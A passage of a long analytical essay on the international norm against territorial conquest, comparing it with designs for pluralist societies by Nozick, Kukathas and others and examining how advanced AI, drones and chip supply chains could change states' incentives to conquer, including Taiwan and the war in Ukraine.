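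Governments can reuse the claim of protecting a threatened people to justify annexation, as Putin did when he cited Kosovo in his March 2014 speech annexing Crimea. But the excuse is much older than the norm that is supposed to have produced it, since Hitler claimed to be protecting persecuted Germans when he demanded the Sudetenland in 1938. Gilman and colleagues reply that the old justification was to unite a people, while the new one is to prevent an atrocity, but both rely mainly on the claim to protect one's own kin. They also date the formal collapse of the norm against annexation to Trump's recognition of Israeli sovereignty over the Golan Heights in 2019, which is hard to reconcile with the 143 votes in the UN General Assembly against Russia's annexations in 2022.

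They also list Cambodia and Uganda among the atrocities that no outside state intervened to stop, though Vietnam overthrew the Cambodian government and Tanzania the Ugandan one. They could answer that neither invader was mainly trying to stop the killing. If so, the record before the 1990s suggests that rescue tended to come from neighbours who had been attacked, and that norms played little part in it.

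### Which peoples get a state?

Self-determination is the right of a people to choose its own political status. In practice governments applied it to colonies, which limited how far it corrected the rule's bias towards states. Elden points out that the Charter's version belonged to non-sovereign territories rather than to peoples, and that each colony acquired territorial integrity once it became independent. A people inside a colony therefore usually had one chance at self-determination, which it had to exercise jointly with everybody else within the colonial border.

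Biafra and Iraqi Kurdistan both got little outside help when they sought independence. When Biafra, the largely Igbo south-east of Nigeria, declared independence in 1967, the Organisation of African Unity backed the Nigerian government. Only four African states recognised Biafra, including Tanzania, whose president had championed inherited borders but thought that a state lost its claim on a people it could not protect. Perhaps a million people died before Biafra surrendered in 1970. In 2017 nearly 93 per cent of voters in Iraqi Kurdistan chose independence, but Iraq's army moved against the Kurds within weeks and no major power took their side.

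In Goa, the anti-colonial exception conflicted with the ban on force. Portugal had ruled this enclave on India's west coast since 1510 and regarded it as a Portuguese province. India invaded with overwhelming force in December 1961 and took it in about two days. India's ambassador told the Security Council that Portugal had no title, because colonial conquest did not create one, and that ending colonialism mattered more than objections based on the Charter. Seven of the Council's eleven members supported a resolution calling for India to withdraw, but the Soviet Union vetoed it. The American ambassador, Adlai Stevenson, warned that the UN might not survive such precedents.

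India's reasoning applied the new rule retroactively to Portugal's conquest of Goa four and a half centuries earlier. Few governments would accept that in general, since it would put most borders in doubt. But governments made an exception for European colonies, which they regarded as a continuing wrong, and in 1970 the General Assembly confirmed that a colony has a status separate from the state that rules it. Portugal recognised the transfer in 1974. Ending colonial rule does not necessarily free a colony's people, however. India never asked Goans whether they wanted to join it. Argentina made a similar anti-colonial case for the Falklands in 1982, although the islanders wanted to stay British. When the people of East Timor finally voted, in 1999, more than three-quarters rejected Indonesian rule.

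### What fixed borders do to weak states

Secure borders can also harm the people inside them. In Europe, the threat of conquest forced rulers to build armies, which required taxes, officials and some cooperation from taxpayers. The political scientist Boaz Atzili argues in *Good Fences, Bad Neighbors* (2012) that "border fixity" removed this pressure from states that were already weak. *The Return of Conquest?* gives the example of Mobutu Sese Seko, the dictator of Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo), who could concentrate on enriching himself partly because he didn't need a strong army to keep his borders.

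Atzili finds that fixed borders make conflict more likely where states are weak, because rebels and refugees cross frontiers that nobody controls. In 1996 Rwanda sent troops into Zaire, where those responsible for its genocide had regrouped among the refugees, and Mobutu fell the next year. The sociologist Ann Hironaka finds, and Fazal also reports, that neighbours barred from taking each other's land instead prolong each other's civil wars, as South Africa did in Angola.

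Atzili's finding is better read as showing a drawback of the rule, which keeps a state in existence whether or not it governs, than as evidence that conquest would have helped. War strengthened the European states that survived it, but most of their rivals vanished. Botswana built a capable government within its inherited borders, and many states failed for reasons that have little to do with borders.

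### Do states deserve the protection?

The American political theorist Michael Walzer gave the best-known defence of protecting states for the sake of their peoples in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He argued that people who live together over generations build a common life, and that a state's independence protects this "communal integrity". Following John Stuart Mill, he held that a people has self-determination when it works out its own politics, even if it ends up unfree, and loses it when foreigners install free institutions. He allowed intervention to help a people already fighting for independence, to counter another state's intervention in a civil war, and to stop massacre or enslavement. India's 1971 war in East Pakistan met his test of rescue because its troops left quickly and did not replace Pakistani rule with their own.

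David Luban objected in *Just War and Human Rights* (1980) that Walzer confuses the nation with the state. People may share a language, a history and a way of life and still owe nothing to the government that rules them, so a tyranny cannot claim their rights as its own. Luban would judge a war by whether it defends basic human rights, such as security and subsistence, and is proportionate. Charles Beitz, in *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979), attacked the comparison between states and persons, arguing that a state's claim to be left alone, unlike a person's, depends on how justly its institutions treat the people under them.

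Walzer replied in *The Moral Standing of States* (1980) that citizens may judge their government illegitimate and rebel, but foreigners must presume that it fits its community unless the lack of fit is glaring, because they know too little of its history and the choice is not theirs. He imagined that Sweden could painlessly turn all Algerians into Swedish-style social democrats by slipping a chemical into their water supply. Even if this left them better off, he thought, Sweden would have wronged them. Luban objected that a repressive government fits its people as the sole of a boot fits a face.

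The Swedish example is persuasive because the Algerians in it have not asked for the change. It is less persuasive where people have voted against their rulers and the rulers have ignored the vote, as González's supporters say happened in Venezuela. Luban and Beitz can argue that Maduro had no right to be left in power, but even by their standards the raid was hard to justify, since it left his officials governing and the voters waiting for a change of government. Walzer can point out that an intervener strong enough to remove a government is usually strong enough to choose the next one, and will choose in its own interests. His argument for caution about foreign intervention holds up better against his critics than his account of why states have rights does.

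The rule preserves a plurality of independent governments on inherited territory. It protects a way of life that has its own state, but a minority in someone else's state has to rely on that state's tolerance. Venezuelans still have a country whose government they may one day choose, unlike Poles after the partition of 1795. The Kurds have no state of their own and are divided among four states whose borders the rule protects.

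## Do designs for pluralist societies contain the same rule?

The Kurds would do better in the societies that some philosophers have designed, where any group can set up a community and live by its own rules. These philosophers don't have to start from existing borders. If they still forbid communities to take one another over, the rule against conquest probably meets a need of pluralist orders in general, not only of the governments that signed the UN Charter. This test is imperfect, because the philosophers all grew up with the state system and at least one of them modeled his design on it.

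### Nozick's framework for utopia

The best-known design is in the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), by the American philosopher Robert Nozick. He asks readers to imagine the world they would most like to live in, with any inhabitants they choose, provided that every inhabitant may leave for a world that he or she has imagined. He calls a world an "association" if everyone is free to leave it, and an "east-berlin" if some inhabitants are not.

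An association is stable only if no group of its members would do better by leaving together. Anyone who imagines a world in which he is an exploiting monarch will therefore soon be alone there. Suppose that ten people produce 100 between them and the monarch takes 55, leaving 5 for each of the other nine. If those nine could produce 90 without him, they would have 10 each, so they would all move to a copy of that world that excludes him.

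In this model, one association can affect another only by attracting its members, so conquest is impossible. Real communities can invade their neighbours, so Nozick puts them under a minimal state, which protects people against force, theft and fraud and does little else. The state would stop communities from "invading and seizing others, their persons or assets", settle disputes that they could not settle peacefully, and enforce each person's right to leave.

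Nozick sorts utopians by how they would treat people who disagree with them. An existential utopian wants a certain kind of community to exist for those who like it. A missionary utopian wants everyone to live in that kind of community but will use only persuasion, while an imperialistic utopian is willing to use force. Nozick expects existential and missionary utopians to support the framework. He does not try to win over the imperialists, who will oppose it as long as anyone disagrees with them.

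Which of his categories a group falls into may depend on its strength as much as on its convictions. The Soviet Union behaved like a missionary towards France and Italy, where it subsidised communist parties, and like an imperialist towards the Baltic states, which its army could overrun. An order that tolerates missionaries still needs a way to stop them if they become strong enough to use force.

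### Expansion without armies

Nozick objects only to forced expansion. Under his framework, one community could win over the members of all the others, and he accepts that a single way of life might then prevail everywhere. International law similarly allows one state to join another voluntarily, as East Germany did with West Germany in 1990.

The American blogger Scott Alexander was more worried about influence. In *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014) he imagined a newly discovered chain of islands where any group of like-minded people could found a colony. A central government called UniGov would tax the colonies, prevent wars between them and protect everyone's right to leave. It would also prevent what he called memetic contamination, so nobody could broadcast a certain kind of media into a colony that wanted to live without it.

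Ramsahoye (2026), in *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?*, applies this worry to a world with advanced AI. He fears a "monocultural takeover" in which one culture displaces all the others. A state with a large technological lead might impose its culture by force, but a set of ideas might also take over because it spreads well, without anyone intending it to. He thinks propaganda fitted to each person's psychology could make this easier. He worries equally about the opposite outcome, in which communities protect themselves by screening every incoming message and closing their borders, so their members cannot leave or learn of anywhere else to go.

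A ban on unwelcome ideas is much harder to apply than a ban on invasion. Everyone can see an army cross a border, but a film studio that overwhelms a small culture behaves much like any other exporter. Governments have kept the two issues separate. Their duty of non-intervention covers only coercion, and their closest equivalent to Alexander's rule is a 2005 UNESCO convention that affirms a state's right to protect its own cultural industries.

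Threats fall between persuasion and force. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, a research institute that studies the transition to advanced AI, consider a future in which groups with rival values trade so that each gets much of what it cares about. They warn that threats could spoil such bargains, because a group might extort concessions by threatening to do something the others find terrible. The Charter's ban would cover such threats only if they were threats of armed force.

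### Who would stop an invader?

Nozick and Alexander both rely on a central authority stronger than any single community. This authority prevents communities from conquering one another, but it could dominate them all. Nozick recognised that such an authority would be hard to control, but said he had nothing to add to the existing literature on federations and checks and balances.

The United States is a working example of this arrangement. Its constitution forbids the states to make war without the consent of Congress, unless they are invaded, and lets the Supreme Court settle disputes between them. People can move freely between states, and no state has conquered its neighbour. But the central authority has not been neutral or minimal. In 1835 Ohio and the Michigan Territory sent militias to a disputed strip of land around Toledo. Congress gave the strip to Ohio, which unlike Michigan had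 votes in Congress, and compensated Michigan with land further north. When eleven states tried to leave the union in 1860 and 1861, the federal government fought a war to keep them in.

Nozick's defence of the minimal state also contains an argument that a conqueror could use. He imagines people hiring private agencies to protect them, until one agency dominates an area. That agency may forbid people who haven't joined it to enforce their own rights by methods it considers too risky, provided that it compensates them, which it can do by protecting them. He argues that a state could arise this way without violating anyone's rights.

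Nozick noted in an endnote that a government might reason the same way. Nation A could forbid nation B to arm, absorb it, and present its protection of B's citizens as the compensation it owed them. He left it as "an exercise for the reader" to explain why this does not excuse the aggression. One answer is that B's citizens already have a government to protect them, and nobody has shown that their army is a danger. But a strong state can nearly always claim that a neighbour's army is dangerous. When Putin announced the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, he said one of his aims was to demilitarise the country.

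The political theorist Chandran Kukathas wants no such authority. His book *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003) describes a free society as islands in a sea of mutual toleration, with overlapping, competing jurisdictions, none of which stands above the rest. He modeled it on international society. According to the blog post *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?*, he later argued against Nozick that the minimal state would be a poor guardian of utopia and that anarchy would serve better. The state's taxes might destroy communities that produce little surplus, and once it guaranteed the right to leave, it would have to decide what that right involved.

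If one island in this archipelago invades another, only other islands can help the victim. States are in the same position, and the fate of most of Europe's small states before 1900 suggests what may happen to small islands without a strong shared rule. Kukathas can point out that an authority able to prevent invasions could also do far more damage than any one island. But without such an authority, small communities would depend on the restraint of larger ones, which he cannot guarantee.

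Michael Walzer's *On Toleration* (1997) draws on history to describe five regimes under which different groups have lived together in peace: multinational empires, international society, states made up of several nations (such as Switzerland), nation-states and immigrant societies. Walzer regarded international society as weak but tolerant, since states put up with one another's practices even when their own governments are intolerant.

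Empires had a central enforcer, which international society lacks. Walzer's *Five Regimes of Toleration* explains that the subject peoples of Persia, Ptolemaic Egypt and Rome ran many of their own affairs, while imperial officials governed relations between them under a common code. The code aimed at minimal fairness, as the imperial centre understood it. These empires were real examples of Alexander's archipelago, with the imperial centre as UniGov, but most of their communities had joined because the centre conquered them. Nozick and Alexander would want people to consent to the central authority, but there are few known examples of an authority that strong beginning by consent.

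Walzer does not think a stronger organisation alone would be enough. In a 1999 lecture, *International Society*, he called the Kosovo war a prime example of the failure of international society, whose members had responded too late and then intervened badly. He blamed a lack of political will.

Some recent designs rely on the character of their members for peace. In *Globalization and the Public Realm*, Nardin argues that, given the obstacles to a global state, extending the rule of law to the whole world implies a universal confederation of states that each observe it at home. In *Liberalism Forever* (2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib imagine a similar arrangement on a larger scale, a vast civilisation of self-governing planets under many federated levels, with weaker requirements at the levels that cover more planets. The widest level has only the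 ground rules needed for peaceful relations, so it resembles the UN Charter. But Goldstein and Salib also want markets and democracy throughout, so their civilisation would admit fewer ways of life than the UN does, as would Nardin's confederation.

MacAskill's essay *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026) is less specific. He proposes that societies aim for an intermediate state from which they could still reach an excellent future, whatever that turns out to be. He suggests that some things are useful to a society regardless of what its members want, including the ability to coordinate to avoid war. He also wants enough stability that nobody can easily overturn the arrangement. This seems to require some ban on takeovers, but MacAskill does not propose one or say who would enforce it, and he presents his list as provisional.

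His other work suggests why he might hesitate over an enforcer. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) lists preventing autocracy after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work) as one way of keeping options open. Goldstein and Salib complain that viatopia is only "faint-heartedly liberal", because a proposal that sounds liberal in the abstract could become illiberal once someone had to implement it.

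### Illiberal islands and the right to leave

Most of these designers give communities wide freedom over their own members. Nozick lets one commune require equal sharing and another community restrict books or sexual behaviour, although he thinks a state may do none of this. He defends the difference partly because people in a small community can't avoid one another and may own its land jointly. Kukathas goes further. According to Norton's *Illiberal groups in a liberal society* (2021), Kukathas values freedom of association partly because it serves people who have no interest in freedom. They can live by beliefs they never chose, and a member who will not follow the rules can leave or be expelled.

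The moral case for Kukathas's design therefore depends mostly on the right to leave. He told Big Think that he chose his title with Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn's *The Gulag Archipelago* in mind, because the Soviet prison camps were islands whose inhabitants could not leave. Baccarini and Perhat, in *Living According to Conscience*, share his aim of protecting conscience but argue that freedom to exit does not protect it adequately. The feminist philosopher Susan Moller Okin had similarly objected that girls in strict patriarchal groups may grow up without the education or confidence needed to leave.

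Nozick anticipated some of this when he observed that "If you don't like it here, don't join" is a stronger argument than "If you don't like it here, leave", because people put down roots. He suggested a contract that promised members compensation if the community changed. He also thought somebody must make sure children know about other ways of life, even if their parents would rather they didn't. Enforcing this would mean inspecting how communities raise their children, the kind of interference that made Kukathas distrust an enforcer.

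| | Forbidden expansion | Who stops it | What a community may do to its members | Whether members may leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State system since 1945 | Taking a state's territory by force or threat | Other states, if they choose, or the Security Council, if no permanent member objects | Human-rights law sets limits, but others rarely enforce them | The law lets people leave but obliges no other country to admit them |
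| Nozick | Forcing people into a community or seizing their assets | A minimal state | Impose the rules they accepted by joining | Yes, and the minimal state enforces the right |
| Kukathas | Forcing one group's authority on another | No single authority | Enforce even very illiberal rules | Yes, but nobody above the group guarantees it |
| Alexander | War, and unwanted media | UniGov | Impose the colony's rules | Yes, and UniGov protects the right |
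| Walzer's empires | Attacks by one subject people on another | Imperial officials | Run most of their communal life | Often not, since empires tended to tie people to their group |
| MacAskill | War and other destructive competition | Open | Open | Open |

All of these arrangements rule out war between communities, but the post-war rule protects territory, while Nozick's framework protects people and what they own. A conqueror therefore breaks the post-war rule even if most of the inhabitants welcome his soldiers. Under Nozick's framework, a community that everyone has left can disappear without anybody being wronged, and a region that wants to leave a larger community has a good claim to do so. His ban on conquest and his right of exit both follow from the idea that nobody may force a way of life on anyone else, but states accepted only the ban.

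### How far the comparison holds

The right to leave is much weaker between states than in the designs. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 gives everyone the right to leave any country, but no general right to enter another. Nozick's and Kukathas's communities may also refuse newcomers, so their dissidents need many communities to choose from or room to found a new one. There are only about two hundred states, and they claim nearly all the habitable land. A commenter on *Why I think Archipelago is the worst post on Slate Star*, a hostile reply to Alexander, noted that the secession of California or Texas would be a step towards Alexander's archipelago, but states usually resist secession, sometimes with force.

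Free exit might discourage conquest, since a conqueror gains less if people can leave, but the record is not encouraging. When Germany annexed Alsace-Lorraine in 1871, the peace treaty let inhabitants keep French nationality if they moved to France by October 1872. Roughly 160,000 people, about a tenth of the population, chose France, but only some 50,000 had moved by the deadline. Most people stayed with their farms, jobs and relatives, so Germany kept a large population even though it had let the dissatisfied leave. A harsher conqueror would have closed the border.

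The experience of states is useful to Nozick and Alexander, who both assume an enforcer, because governments with rival values have mostly refrained from absorbing one another for eighty years even though nobody could compel the strongest of them. Charbel Raphael, commenting on MacAskill's idea, cited the UN Charter for this reason as a case of "alignment without uniformity". A designer who distrusts central power can take some hope from it. But nuclear weapons, American power and the falling value of land probably also helped prevent conquest, and the designer of an archipelago cannot count on any equivalent.

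Critics of the state system can answer that these designs were meant to replace it. Econlib's *Subversive Innovation* reads Nozick's framework as a strategy for creating new communities "despite the imposed Westphalian order". On this view, the rule against conquest protects governments from one another, but few people chose their state, and many could not leave it if they tried. The rule also protects the borders of states that keep their people in, which Nozick calls "east-berlins". An agreement between such governments does not show that free communities would live together in the same way.

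The critics are right that the state system is a poor picture of a free society. It is still good evidence on whether rivals can refrain from conquering one another, because governments that trap their own people are among the least likely to respect their neighbours out of principle. Borders can also preserve places for people to escape to. About three million people left East Germany before its government built the Berlin Wall in 1961. If the Soviet Union had taken West Germany as well, they would have had to go much further to escape.

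## How could advanced AI change the motive and means for conquest?

Besides the rule against conquest, the long restraint among states has depended partly on nuclear weapons, American power, the cost of war and the falling value of land. Advanced AI, meaning systems that can do most kinds of work as well as people and more cheaply, could change several of these conditions at once. No country's economy runs on such systems yet, so arguments about their effects rely on economic reasoning, simple models and evidence from today's much cruder weapons.

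In the formula for a would-be conqueror's decision, p × V − (1 − p) × L − S, p is the chance of success, V is the value of the land, L is the loss from a failed attack, and S is the penalty that other states impose. AI could raise V, reduce L, lower S, and move p in either direction.

### What would be worth taking

Conquering an advanced economy has brought poor returns partly because so much of its wealth lies in people's skills, and skilled people can flee, strike or work slowly. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect AI to change what makes a country rich. A large collection of capable AI agents would rival a skilled workforce, so spending on machines would in effect buy labour. A country's power would then depend less on its population and more on the quality of its AI and the number of chips available to run it.

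The machines would still need electricity, metals, cooling water and land. When one input becomes plentiful, producers compete for the inputs that are still scarce. If ovens and bakers cost almost nothing, the price of bread would consist mostly of wheat and fuel, and the owners of wheat fields would collect most of the income. Automation could likewise shift income to the owners of copper mines, gas fields and sites with cheap power. Evidence from Markowitz and his co-authors suggests that a shift of income back towards land would revive competition for territory.

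Countries can also buy what they lack. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) models two rival countries whose AI industries need specialised chips, electricity, water, data and trained staff. A country that runs short at home can draw on foreign suppliers and keep growing for longer, so it has little reason to invade while those suppliers will sell. Germany and Japan lost confidence in their suppliers in the 1930s, and some of that doubt has returned. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, although it has relaxed some limits, and in 2025 China restricted exports of rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics.

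A leading state might also want land to make its lead last. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), countries with a temporary technological advantage have often consolidated it by seizing territory. Land remains an advantage after rivals have copied the technology. Russia used better weapons to help expand its territory about fifty-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, and the modern Russian state still owes much of its power to this expansion. However, Russia took most of that land from peoples whom no rule against conquest protected.

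AI could also make growth depend less on land. Better software gets more work out of the same chips and electricity, and cheap solar panels let countries without oil produce their own energy. A country that can double its output this way has less reason to seize its neighbour's mines.

### Taiwan

Taiwan is the clearest current example of a territory that AI has made more valuable. TSMC, a company there, makes the great majority of the world's most advanced chips, including most of those used to train leading AI models. The Chinese government claims the island and has never ruled out using force to take it. Its claim dates from the end of the Chinese civil war in 1949, almost four decades before TSMC was founded, so chips add to an older motive.

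An invader that seized chip plants might still not get the chips. The plants rely on Dutch machines, Japanese chemicals, American software and engineers who could leave, which fits Brooks's argument about production chains. The fighting could also wreck the plants. *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Spillovers* (2021), an economic theory paper, models the attacker's pay-off as p(V − δs) − cs, where p is the probability of winning, V the value of the undamaged territory, s the attacker's effort, c the cost of each unit of effort and δ the damage each unit does to the territory. Fighting harder makes the attacker more likely to win but leaves the territory worth less. For a chip plant, δ is very high, because a power cut can stop it and a single shell can ruin it.

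A government that could not run the plants might still want to deny their output to a rival. Clancy and Naugle recount that on 1 March 2026 Iran deliberately hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and that debris from a drone damaged a third in Bahrain. Iran was not trying to annex the Emirates. So AI may give governments more reason to bomb or blockade one another's territory than to take it. Bombing or blockading would break Article 2(4) but not the rule against conquest.

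Taiwan's advanced chips also give other countries a reason to defend it, which may raise the penalty for attacking it. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that the United States make advanced chips at home so that it doesn't depend on Taiwan. If it made them at home, an invasion would do less harm to the world economy, but Washington would have less to lose by staying out.

Taiwan is also a hard case for the law. Only about a dozen governments recognise it as a state, and Beijing regards any use of force there as an internal matter, outside the "international relations" that Article 2(4) covers. The UN General Assembly's 1970 declaration also forbids force across international lines of demarcation, such as armistice lines, but China and Taiwan have never agreed on such a line. Beijing would therefore have a better excuse than Russia had in Ukraine, and governments that wanted to keep trading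 with China could more easily accept that excuse.

### An attack with fewer soldiers

Kant expected citizens with a say in the matter to be slow to start wars, because they would have to do the fighting and pay for it. Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human operator, would spare them the fighting. They could also remove what may be the main limit on Russia's army in Ukraine, its casualties. Major General Oleh Apostol, who commands Ukraine's Air Assault Forces, said in November 2026 that heavy casualties were limiting the Russian offensive despite Russia's advantage in manpower (Moroziuk, 2026, *Russia's advance in Ukraine has slowed significantly, Air Assault Forces commander says*). An army of machines would be limited by factory output instead, and its government would not have to explain losses to soldiers' families.

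Armies are still far from replacing human soldiers with machines. *Russia steps up fixed-wing drone use near Lyman as ground freezes* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that Russian infantrymen near Lyman, in the Donetsk region, were still trying to slip through Ukrainian lines in groups of two to four at the end of November. *Seven Days Inside the Killzone*, from the Ukrainian government outlet UNITED24 Media, describes Russian ground robots in the same region. Most of the drones were still remotely piloted in 2025, according to *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025).

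It is also uncertain how much casualties restrain public opinion. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2023), a doctoral dissertation, found that robotic technology had no significant effect on Russian support for a military intervention in a hypothetical scenario, while moral arguments moved opinion most. This is mildly encouraging for the norm against conquest because it suggests that the public cares whether a war is right, not only how many soldiers will die. But people might answer differently once a real war had killed people they knew. An autocrat may also worry less about public opinion than about soldiers deserting or refusing orders, which robots would not do.

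Robots might also change the small seizures that make up most attempts at conquest. A government could land machines on an empty reef without risking lives, and an ambitious officer would have even less to lose. The reef's owner could station machines there first, but they may be a poor deterrent because a state is unlikely to start a war over damaged robots.

### Holding what an army has taken

The US Army's 2006 counter-insurgency manual suggested about twenty soldiers or police for every thousand inhabitants. For Taiwan's 23 million people, that would mean some 460,000, and a force of that size is a large part of the cost of conquest. Facial-recognition cameras, software that monitors phone calls in any language and automated tax offices could reduce the number needed. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI surveillance might make a totalitarian regime unshakable once it has gained a monopoly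 on power through AI. The same tools would also help an occupier.

The nearest real case, China's policing of Xinjiang, suggests that surveillance requires more manpower before it replaces any. From 2016 the Chinese authorities covered this largely Muslim region with checkpoints, cameras and phone inspections. They also advertised roughly 100,000 security jobs there within a year and detained perhaps a million people. Few conquerors could spend so much on a region of about 25 million people, and China already controlled Xinjiang when the campaign began.

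Automation would matter more if it let an occupier do without the inhabitants' work. When France occupied the Ruhr in 1923 to collect coal, German miners and railwaymen refused to work and for months kept much of it from leaving. The occupier of an automated mine would need only a few technicians, whom it could bring from home. Occupiers could then exploit any conquered economy with few local workers, as they can an oilfield. The inhabitants would be worse off, because an occupier that does not need their labour has less reason to feed them or let them stay.

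Cheap drones make occupation harder as long as the victim keeps fighting. In 2025, Russian lorries could use the highways in occupied eastern Ukraine to within about twenty miles of the front with little fear of attack. In 2026, Ukrainian drones were hitting those routes and leaving front-line troops short of ammunition, according to *Ten Months of War to Gain 46 Square Miles* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times.

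### Self-sufficiency and sanctions

Automation could make many states harder to punish with an embargo than Iraq was in 1990. According to *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), countries rely less on trade as robots take over mining, manufacturing and farming, and solar power replaces imported fuel. Trade then becomes a weaker tool of diplomacy, while preparations for war increase. Refusing to recognize a conquest would also lose some force, because a conqueror that mines the seized land with its own machines and sells the output at home has less need for foreign investors who worry about legal title.

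Most countries pursuing self-sufficiency through AI would first become more dependent on foreign suppliers. Very few states can make advanced AI chips, and none makes them without foreign parts or machines. While that lasts, a ban on selling chips could hurt a conqueror more than the oil embargo hurt Iraq. Sanctions would first lose force against a state that built the whole supply chain at home, and that state would probably already be among the strongest.

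Self-sufficiency also weakens the motive for conquest, because a country that needs little from abroad has less reason to take its neighbour's resources.

### How offence and defence change with scale

The most contested question is how AI would affect the chance that conquest succeeds. Scholars have long debated the offence-defence balance, the relative ease of attacking and defending, and have usually treated it as a property of a period's weapons. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that it also depends on how much both sides invest, so it can shift even if their relative investment stays the same.

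Their model of an invasion has a front with several points where the attacker might break through. The defender does not know which points the attacker will choose, so it spreads its forces evenly. The attacker concentrates as many troops as will fit at a few points. Defenders have cover, so the attacker must outnumber them locally. Suppose there are ten points, each with room for one unit from each side, and the attacker loses two units for every defending unit it meets.

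| Units on each side | Defenders at each point | Points attacked | Units that break through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0 |

When each side has one unit, the attacker meets a tenth of a unit at its chosen point, loses 0.2 and gets 0.8 through. When each has two units, more gets through. But the attacker can send at most one unit to any point, while the defender's force at each point keeps growing, so when each side has five units, nothing gets through. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. They illustrate it with the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that Germany went around in 1940. France had not extended the line along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, so the defence might well have done better if both sides had had twice the resources.

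AI and robotics multiply the number of weapons an army can field. On this model, adding cheap drones would first help attackers and later help defenders, provided that defenders can fill every gap. Missiles probably do not follow this pattern. If each interceptor hits four times in five, about two of ten missiles would get past ten interceptors, and about twenty of a hundred would get past a hundred. Interceptors would get in one another's way long before there were enough to stop every missile. The two authors consider it plausible, but far from certain, that drones could stop every attacker, since they can hover, coordinate and attack several targets in turn.

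Governments still seize unguarded places along long borders and coasts, and cheap machines could guard them. However, *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues, in the context of cyberattacks on companies, that greater scale helps only defenders who invest. A poor state with a long coast may not make that investment.

The model also assumes that the defender cannot tell where the attack will come. Better sensors would help the defender, and better deception would help the attacker, as it helped the Allies in Normandy in 1944. In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Burdette (2026) reports that RAND researchers want the American military to use AI for deception as well as for mass.

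A large force of cheap weapons can defeat a smaller force of better ones. In a RAND scenario described in ScienceBlog's *Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, 950 cheap drones defeat 300 autonomous jets, even though the jets can destroy nine opponents for every one lost. The result fits Lanchester's square law, a First World War formula that multiplies a force's quality by the square of its numbers. The jets score 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones 950², or 902,500. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that this kind of exchange is especially dangerous for the United States, whose forces rely heavily on expensive aircraft carriers and fighters. If cheap weapons can keep American ships away from a friendly country's coast, that country loses part of the protection that has deterred its neighbours, although it can also use cheap weapons to sink an invader's ships.

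Critics doubt that there is a single offense-defense balance. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists several things the phrase might measure, including the incentive to attack and the damage an attack does, and concludes that an overall verdict is probably not very useful. *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1*, an online essay, argues that technologies have no built-in balance and that even a defensive weapon can be destabilising. For example, a state that can shoot down its rival's missiles can attack without fearing retaliation.

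States also do not necessarily become worse off as attack gets easier. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, a later paper that Dafoe co-wrote, models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, because they need few arms to keep the peace. They do worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because deterrence is expensive and the wars that still happen are large. With a very large offensive advantage, wars are likely but short and inexpensive. That result concerns the welfare of states in general, and a state abolished by such a war would still be worse off.

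### Two lessons from Ukraine

In Ukraine, cheap drones have helped a defender with fewer men slow an invading army. Ukraine expected to produce 4.5 million drones in 2025. Russian forces gained only 46 square miles in the first ten months of 2026, against 1,874 in all of 2025, according to Institute for the Study of War figures reported by the Hindustan Times. An analyst at the institute attributes the slowdown to Ukraine's new campaign of mid-range drone strikes on supply routes. Near the town of Dobropillia, Russian troops outnumbered Ukrainians about six to one, by a Ukrainian officer's estimate, and were advancing slowly with heavy losses.

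But the same drones also helped an attack when Ukraine launched Operation Vivaldi around Lyman in September 2026. Ukrainian forces struck Russian supply lines, watched Russian positions and hit Russian drone pilots as the assault began, and then sent in tanks and infantry. By mid-October they had retaken 107 square miles, according to the Ukrainian commander. Ukraine was recovering its own territory, but an invader could use the same method.

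Operation Vivaldi also shows how slowly a new way of fighting spreads, even within one army. The corps that carried it out is among Ukraine's best and had ample resources, and it is unclear whether others can repeat it. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) similarly cautions that if capable AI reaches the combatants in smaller wars more slowly than the paper assumes, the effects it forecasts will come later or be weaker. Slow diffusion delays the danger, but it can also give the first country to master the technology a longer lead over its neighbours.

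### The calculation with new numbers

All the numbers in this table are illustrative, on the same arbitrary scale as before, and none is an estimate for a real country.

| Situation | p | V | L | S | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 0.5 | 10 | 8 | 3 | −2 |
| AI makes success likely | 0.9 | 10 | 8 | 3 | +5.2 |
| AI changes all four terms a little | 0.6 | 12 | 6 | 2 | +2.8 |
| Self-sufficient state that also needs land less | 0.5 | 6 | 8 | 1 | −2 |
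| AI makes success likely and the invader captures chip plants intact | 0.9 | 20 | 8 | 3 | +14.2 |
| The same invasion wrecks most of the plants | 0.9 | 4 | 8 | 3 | −0.2 |
| AI strengthens the defender | 0.2 | 10 | 8 | 3 | −7.4 |
| AI strengthens the defender and doubles the land's value | 0.2 | 20 | 8 | 3 | −5.4 |

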